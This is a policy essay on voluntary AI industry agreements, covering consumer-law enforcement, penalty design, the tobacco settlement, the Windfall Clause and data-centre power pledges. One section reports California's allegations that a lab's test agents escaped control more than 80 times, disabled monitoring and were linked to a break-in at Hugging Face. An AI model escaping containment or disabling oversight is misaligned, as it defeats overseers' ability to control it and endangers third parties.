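Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful about voluntary schemes. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, they draw lessons from aviation and nuclear power, where they consider industry bodies key to improving safety. They argue that such bodies can use AI companies' expertise without burdening the companies too heavily. But aviation and nuclear power both have strong regulators, so their record is weak evidence for what an industry body could achieve in AI without a strong regulator.

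Part of the nuclear model could still work for AI. One serious accident can bring restrictions on a whole industry, which gives careful companies a reason to pressure careless ones. AI companies could let an independent body rate each of them and show the ratings to all the chief executives and boards, without revealing how any model works. The ratings would have more force if a government had agreed in advance to investigate any company that received the lowest rating.

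### Liability for misleading safety claims

In the United States, the strongest sanction now available may be the ordinary law against deceiving the public. No company had to promise to test its models in secure conditions, but a regulator may be able to sue one that falsely tells customers it does. Consumer law can therefore give some force to a voluntary agreement. For example, the White House accord has no penalty for a signatory that falsely announces it has hired an outside auditor, but the announcement itself could be illegal.

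Besides enforcing competition law, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Two weeks later it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It requested documents about safety incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). With these, investigators can compare what a company told the public with what it did. At the start of October, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer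 Risks*, 2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

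California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a considerable number of people. The nuisance claim could also apply to companies that have made no promises, because it does not depend on a misleading statement. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

The fines might be small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. A $2 billion fine for one defendant would require 800,000 violations, which is conceivable only if the court counted each misled customer separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it works. A court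 order to stop certain tests until the safeguards improve could cost OpenAI much more than the fines, because its competitors would keep going.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. This does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people, but singling out one company is a real problem, because if several take the same risk and a court restrains only one, the others gain an advantage. The FTC's investigation is better in this respect because it covers several companies.

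Politics may limit how far California presses its case. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI-related companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. The state sued anyway, which makes its threat more credible.

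Other states have sued OpenAI mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's suit, filed in June, also names Sam Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Personal liability could put AI executives under some of the same pressure that INPO's meetings put on the heads of power companies.

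### Changing the promise before breaking it

A company that cannot keep a promise may be able to withdraw it. If the company can rewrite its safety policy the day before it would have violated it, p in the deterrence condition falls to zero, and no penalty is large enough to deter the company. Anthropic had already replaced its promise about its fourth safety level when a journalist noticed the gap, and both OpenAI's framework and the Seoul commitments allow similar changes.

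The law against deception does little to stop a company from weakening its safety policy, because a company that announces the change openly has not lied. SB 53 constrains large developers somewhat more. They may still weaken their safety frameworks, but they must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, and they may not make false statements about whether they follow the framework.

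An agreement should let companies correct mistaken rules, but it could require 60 days' notice before a weaker rule takes effect and keep the old rule in force for any model already in training. A company could then respond to new evidence, but it could not avoid a test that its latest model was about to fail. Signatories could also agree that nobody may weaken a common rule without the consent of an outside body. This is the main advantage of a joint agreement over separate policies, which each company can rewrite alone.

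### Whether penalties keep firms away or keep them quiet

Heavy penalties can discourage firms from signing, just as strict legal terms discouraged Flemish industries and some American clothing companies. Even an honest firm might break a rule by accident or be wrongly accused. If the chance of this is 5% and the penalty is $2 billion, signing would cost the firm $100 million on average. If avoiding trouble with the government is worth only $60 million to the firm, it will refuse to sign.

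Better checking eases this problem too. With an 80% chance of catching a deliberate breach, a penalty of about $625 million would be enough, and the honest firm's expected cost would fall to about $31 million, as long as the stricter checks did not produce more false accusations. An agreement can also reserve its largest penalties for deliberate or repeated breaches. A government can make refusal less attractive, as the EU did with the AI Act.

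The effect on disclosure may be more serious. Part of California's case rests on what OpenAI revealed about itself, including how many times it lost control of its agents and its findings that some agents had been able to disable monitoring. Other companies may disclose less after seeing this. The state also complains that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, as a company might if it expected its admissions to be used as evidence.

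The agreement should punish a hidden breach more heavily than one the firm reports itself. Suppose a deliberate breach is worth $500 million, the chance of discovery is 25%, and the penalty for a hidden breach is $4 billion. Hiding it then costs $1 billion on average. If the penalty for a self-reported breach is $700 million, a firm that has broken the rule loses less by confessing, but the breach is still unprofitable. If the penalty for a hidden breach were only $2 billion, hiding it would cost $500 million on average, so any penalty low enough to encourage confession would also make the breach profitable.

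A firm gains nothing from breaking the agreement by accident, so the penalty can be zero if it reports the breach promptly. American aviation works roughly this way. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or licence suspension, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Under European competition law, Daimler could similarly avoid a fine by exposing the carmakers' cartel.

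Evaluators need some protection too. The newsletter AI Central reports that the FTC plans to demand testimony from both the companies and METR, which investigated several of the incidents. If employees expect that what they tell an embedded evaluator will reach a prosecutor, they will tell the evaluator less. An agreement could let evaluators keep routine conversations confidential but require them to report any serious danger that the company fails to fix within a set number of days. Pate took more than three years to get from the chief executive's office to a formal letter to the board, and AI companies now release several generations of models in that time.

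## Agreements to share gains or bear public costs

Companies can promise to cover the costs they impose on the public, or to share the wealth they expect to gain. Outsiders can check these promises more easily than a promise to build safe models, because an accountant can tell whether a company has paid out $100 million. But firms have less reason to make them, because paying strangers brings a firm little except goodwill, while guarding its models against theft protects the firm as well as the public. Firms therefore tend to pay when they fear something worse or need a favour. They also readily promise to share profits they may never earn, since such a promise costs them little today.

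### How American cigarette makers came to pay

In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states billions of dollars a year, with no end date. The states had sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. For four decades, until the mid-1990s, the companies had avoided paying damages in smokers' own lawsuits, mainly by arguing that smokers knew the risks and chose to take them.

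Insiders weakened that defence. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's documents. In 1994 copies reached journalists, members of Congress and Stanton Glantz, a professor whose university later put them online. They included a 1963 memo in which the company's top lawyer wrote that nicotine was addictive. Weeks before the documents came out, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed it was not.

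Mississippi filed the first state lawsuit that May. Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former head of research, testified in the case in 1995 despite a confidentiality agreement, and the company sued him. Liggett, the smallest of the big cigarette makers, then split from the others and settled with several states in 1996. A year later it admitted that smoking causes cancer and agreed to hand over documents about the industry's joint legal strategy.

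The evidence made the companies more likely to lose in court, so they were willing to pay more to settle. The states had also strengthened their case by arguing that they paid for smokers' treatment but had never chosen to smoke. In 1997 the companies offered $368.5 billion over 25 years in return for legal protection that only Congress could grant. When Congress did not pass the necessary law, the companies settled with the states for less money and less protection.

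### Payments that follow sales

The *Master Settlement Agreement* sets a total yearly payment for the industry, which rose from $4.5 billion in 2000 to $9 billion from 2018. Each company pays according to its current market share. The total goes up with inflation and falls roughly in proportion to the number of cigarettes the companies ship. The companies also made initial payments of about $12.7 billion up to 2003 and gave up billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising.

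The formula set each firm's share in advance, unlike the European carmakers' promise of 140 grams. It also made the settlement work much like a cigarette tax. The leading companies raised their wholesale price by 45 cents a pack on the day they signed, so smokers bore much of the cost. That may have helped public health, because people smoke less when cigarettes cost more.

A manufacturer that had not signed could now undercut those that had. The settlement dealt with this partly by cutting the states' payments if the signatories lost customers. For moderate losses the cut, in per cent, is

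3 × (S − 2 − A)

Here S is the signatories' combined market share in 1997 and A is their share now. If their share fell from 98% to 90%, the cut would be 18%, or about $1.6 billion of a $9 billion payment. The cut applies only if independent economists find that the settlement contributed significantly to the loss of market share.

A state could escape the cut by passing a law that removed the outsiders' advantage and enforcing it diligently. States without such a law had to absorb the cuts that others escaped. North Dakota's attorney general, Heidi Heitkamp, warned at a state legislative hearing that the state's payments could fall to zero without the law.

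The model law requires a manufacturer outside the settlement to either join it or pay into an escrow account. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the yearly deposit equals what the manufacturer would have owed as a signatory. The money can be used only to pay a judgment or settlement against that manufacturer. In Pennsylvania, the manufacturer gets it back after 25 years if nobody has sued, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Tobacco Non-Participating Manufacturer NPM Issues*. Small companies also had a reason to join early, because those that signed within 90 days owed nothing on sales up to roughly their existing market share.

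The first version of the law let an outsider reclaim any deposit above the state's share of what the outsider would have paid nationally. If a manufacturer sold only in a state entitled to 2% of the settlement money, it could get back about 98% of its deposit. States closed this loophole over the following years, but by then regional brands had used it to grow.

The vague word "diligently" also led to long disputes over billions of dollars, even though the payment formula was exact. Tobacco Reporter's *US manufacturers reach agreement with some states over MSA payment disputes* (2012) describes a deal in which the three largest companies settled ten years of claims with 17 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. Reynolds alone expected credits of more than $1 billion. Other states went to arbitration.

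### What the states did with the money

The tobacco settlement did not require states to spend their payments on reducing smoking. Federal auditors found that between 2000 and 2005 states put about 30% of the money into health care, 23% into budget shortfalls and only 3.5% into tobacco control.

The settlement did create one recipient with a fixed purpose, a foundation to discourage young people from smoking. State attorneys general, governors and legislators each chose two of its eleven directors, and those six chose the other five, most of them health specialists. The companies had no seats, but the foundation could not lobby or make personal attacks on companies or executives. Its largest source of income would continue after 2003 only if the companies that signed the settlement kept almost the whole market. Their share fell below the required level, so most of the payments stopped.

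States also acquired an interest in cigarette sales, because the payments they received fell when people smoked less. Some had borrowed against future payments. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond to appeal a verdict, and the company warned that it might go bankrupt. More than 30 states that had once sued the company asked the court to reduce the bond. Fewer smokers would eventually save the states money on health care, but governors would have to cover the lost payments in the current year's budget.

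### The Windfall Clause

AI companies could make a similar promise before they earn the money. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that they bind themselves to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The rates would work like income tax bands, based on a company's profits as a share of world output. If world output were $100 trillion, a company that made $2 trillion in profit in a year would owe $209 billion.

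| Band, as a share of world output | Profit in the band | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $100 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $900 billion | 1% | $9 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1,000 billion | 20% | $200 billion |
| Above 10% | none | 50% | $0 |

The company would give away about 10% of its profit, but would owe only $1 billion if it earned $200 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted small early payments like this to test whether the clause worked and whether signatories meant to honour it.

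O'Keefe and colleagues argue that managers can promise to share future gains without breaching their duty to shareholders, because American courts allow corporate donations that could plausibly benefit the company and judge them by what managers could expect at the time. They imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060, and put the present cost of that promise at about $650 million. Discounting at their rate of 10% from 2060 back to 2019 gives closer to $1.1 billion, which is still small compared with the possible payments. They compare the promise to the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time and later brought a gain of more than $5 billion.

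This reply is weaker now. A company that expects a 20% chance of a windfall gives up twenty times as much in expected value by signing as one that expects a 1% chance, and even more if the windfall is only a few years away. Managers could still ask shareholders to approve the promise.

Companies might also hide their profits. Suppose the company in the example split into two, each earning $1 trillion. Each half would owe $9 billion, so the total would fall from $209 billion to $18 billion. A company could also move profits to a subsidiary that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that accounting tricks are a danger and propose careful drafting, monitoring and enforcement. A contract could count the profits of all companies under common control, which would stop the simplest tricks, but a company could still spend the money on more data centres and report no profit.

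Others would prefer a tax, whose revenue democratic governments could spend. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a tax might be better overall. They defend the clause because it could send money abroad and needs only willing companies, not the political majority that a tax requires. *Democratising AI* (2023) calls the clause a "middle-ground approach" and notes the concern that taxes may not reach the profits of an AI monopoly.

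No leading AI company has adopted the clause, but OpenAI once made a comparable promise. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything above that to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in a 2025 restructuring and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the shares instead. Those shares may end up worth more than the original promise. But the company renegotiated the terms once very large profits had become plausible, which is when a windfall promise starts to matter.

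### Separate plans to share AI wealth

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if stockholders approved. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company was valued at $1.5 trillion in its stock-market debut, which would make that stake worth $75 billion. The fund would get another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline still to be announced, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, growth to $2.25 trillion would bring the fund's stake to 7%, worth about $158 billion.

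Anthropic's fund resembles the Windfall Clause in giving the public a larger share as the company grows, and shares are harder to hide than profits. But the extra shares are at the board's discretion, and Anthropic will own the fund. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* explains that because the fund is a limited liability company, it can pay individuals directly but is also exempt from the rule that foundations must distribute at least 5% of their assets. Anthropic has not yet said who will govern the fund.

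Elon Musk replied to Anthropic's plan by promising one SpaceX share to every child in America. The Los Angeles Times article *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026) values the pledge at close to $11 billion and notes that Musk gave no details of how it would work. In April, OpenAI had proposed a national wealth fund that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns to the public. None of the companies has made its contribution conditional on the others', and the plans have no common formula.

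AI companies also face a more drastic threat, Senator Bernie Sanders's June proposal that the public own half of them, according to *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* (Hale, 2026). A company that saw a 10% chance of losing half its shares would face an expected loss of 5% of its shares, the same portion that Anthropic offered. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether such a calculation influenced its offer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepts that taxes on relevant companies could fund long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers.

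### The pledge on electricity costs

On 4 March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new power supplies for their data centres and to pay for the power lines and other upgrades required, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They also agreed to negotiate separate electricity rates and pay them whether or not they used the power. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) presents this as a guarantee that data centres will not raise household bills, but it names no inspector or penalty.

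The promise to pay for unused power matters because utilities recover the cost of equipment over decades. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on equipment for a data centre and charges it $50 million a year for 20 years, ignoring interest. If the data centre closes after five years, $750 million remains unpaid. Split among a million other customers, that comes to $750 each.

A utility can turn the promise into an obligation to pay by using a tariff, a set of rates and conditions that state regulators approve. Florida Power & Light makes data centres sign a 20-year contract and pay for new equipment up front, a minimum bill, and an exit fee if they leave early (WUSF's *FPL tells regulators rate structure complies with data center law* (2026)). In Georgia, the data-centre company Equinix has agreed to cover a local cooperative's costs for more than 20 years, according to Broadband Breakfast's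 *Equinix's Cy McGeady, Who Called Power AI's Binding Constraint, Joins Ratepayer Fights* (2026).

The pledge did not cause all of this. Regulators approved Florida Power & Light's rates in November 2025, four months before the companies signed the pledge. Equinix tied its Georgia contract to the pledge, but it might have needed to offer similar terms anyway to get connected.

A data centre can raise its neighbours' bills even if it pays its own in full. Suppose households need 80 units of generating capacity at $100 each, and a data centre needing 20 more pushes the price of every unit to $130. The data centre pays $2,600, and the households together pay $2,400 more than before. New power stations can hold the price down, but only if they open soon enough.

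Something like this has happened in PJM, the grid that serves 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. Pennsylvania customers' bills have jumped by up to 20% two years in a row because of forecast growth in demand, according to WPSU's *Pa. House panel passes proposals on data center costs, utility company profits* (2026). A review for the data centre industry's trade group tied about half of a recent rise in PJM's capacity price to data centres, but found no historical evidence that they had raised household bills under existing rates (Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026)). So whether signatories are keeping their word depends on whether they promised to pay their own costs or to keep household bills from rising.

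### From a pledge to a law

In July the White House extended the pledge to 23 governors and at least 187 companies, 55 of them utilities (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*). By late November the pledge listed 327 organisations. Adding utilities and governors was useful because they can write the promise into contracts and state rules.

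But a signature does not guarantee adequate terms. In July Duke Energy joined the voluntary pledge, which had no test comparable to state regulators' review of tariffs. That autumn Florida's regulators rejected the tariff its Florida subsidiary had proposed under a new state law requiring data centres to bear their full cost. The commissioners found that the tariff left out some large customers and that Duke had not shown it would protect everyone else, according to WUSF's *Regulators reject Duke’s data center rate structure* (2026). Duke has to submit a new tariff.

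In September the US House voted 417 to 3 for a bill that would have told state regulators to consider charging data centres for the costs they cause, but would not have required them to do so. On 30 September the Senate fell three votes short of the 60 needed to advance it. Opponents called the bill "toothless", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate kills bill that could potentially shield Americans*. Analysts quoted by Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, thought it would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing. Its failure therefore cost households little, and the Democrats who will run the House from January can try for a stricter bill.

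Companies have offered money to the communities where they build data centres. In August Meta announced a $1 billion fund for these communities, according to Semafor's *US tech leaders stage data center charm offensive* (2026). After meeting AI executives on 29 September, Trump said they had agreed to give more support to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs, but he gave no amounts, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). By late October Amazon had matched Meta's $1 billion, and Google said its local spending would reach $1 billion by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *Meta and Amazon pledge $1bn for data center communities*. Google also promised to pay full property tax on new data-centre campuses.

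The three sums total about half a per cent of the more than $600 billion that those companies and Microsoft expected to invest in 2026 alone. Some critics call the payments bribes, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI data centers turn politically toxic as tech giants court skeptical communities* (2026). The article also describes a report in which Senate Democrats accused the companies of seeking local tax breaks and not paying the full cost of expanding the grid.

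Host communities can punish a broken promise by refusing the next data centre. In November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry in all but one. Two days later OpenAI repeated its promise to pay its full power costs and said it would no longer ask officials to sign secrecy agreements. It also asked lawmakers to hold other builders to the same rules, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI pledges to pay full power costs for data centres* reports.

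### Formulas, recipients and outsiders

A fixed formula matters more for payments than for safety. Safety rules often need room for judgement, because nobody knows what the next danger will look like. Payment rules rarely need it, and a firm that gets nothing for its money will use any discretion to pay less. The formula should also be based on something the firm cannot easily move or relabel, such as units sold or shares issued.

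Safety agreements mainly need an independent checker, while payment agreements also need an independent recipient. The payer should not control the fund. The fund also needs a stated purpose, or the money may fill budget gaps, as nearly a quarter of the early tobacco money did. The recipient can also have a conflict of interest. If every family owned AI shares, or a state relied on AI companies for its budget, voters and officials would lose money from a slowdown, even one that safety required. A fund could reduce this conflict by gradually selling its AI shares and investing in the rest of the economy.

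How much protection signatories need from outsiders depends on how the payment affects their costs. A charge on each cigarette let outsiders undercut the signatories immediately, so the settlement could not last without escrow laws or something similar. Electricity tariffs avoid this problem where they apply to every large customer, including those that did not sign the pledge. A promise to share windfall profits does not raise prices today, but it would reduce what investors would pay for a claim on the $2 trillion profit in the earlier example by about 10%. A rival that had not signed could then raise money more cheaply during the race, so AI companies would have good reason to insist that all the leading competitors sign together.
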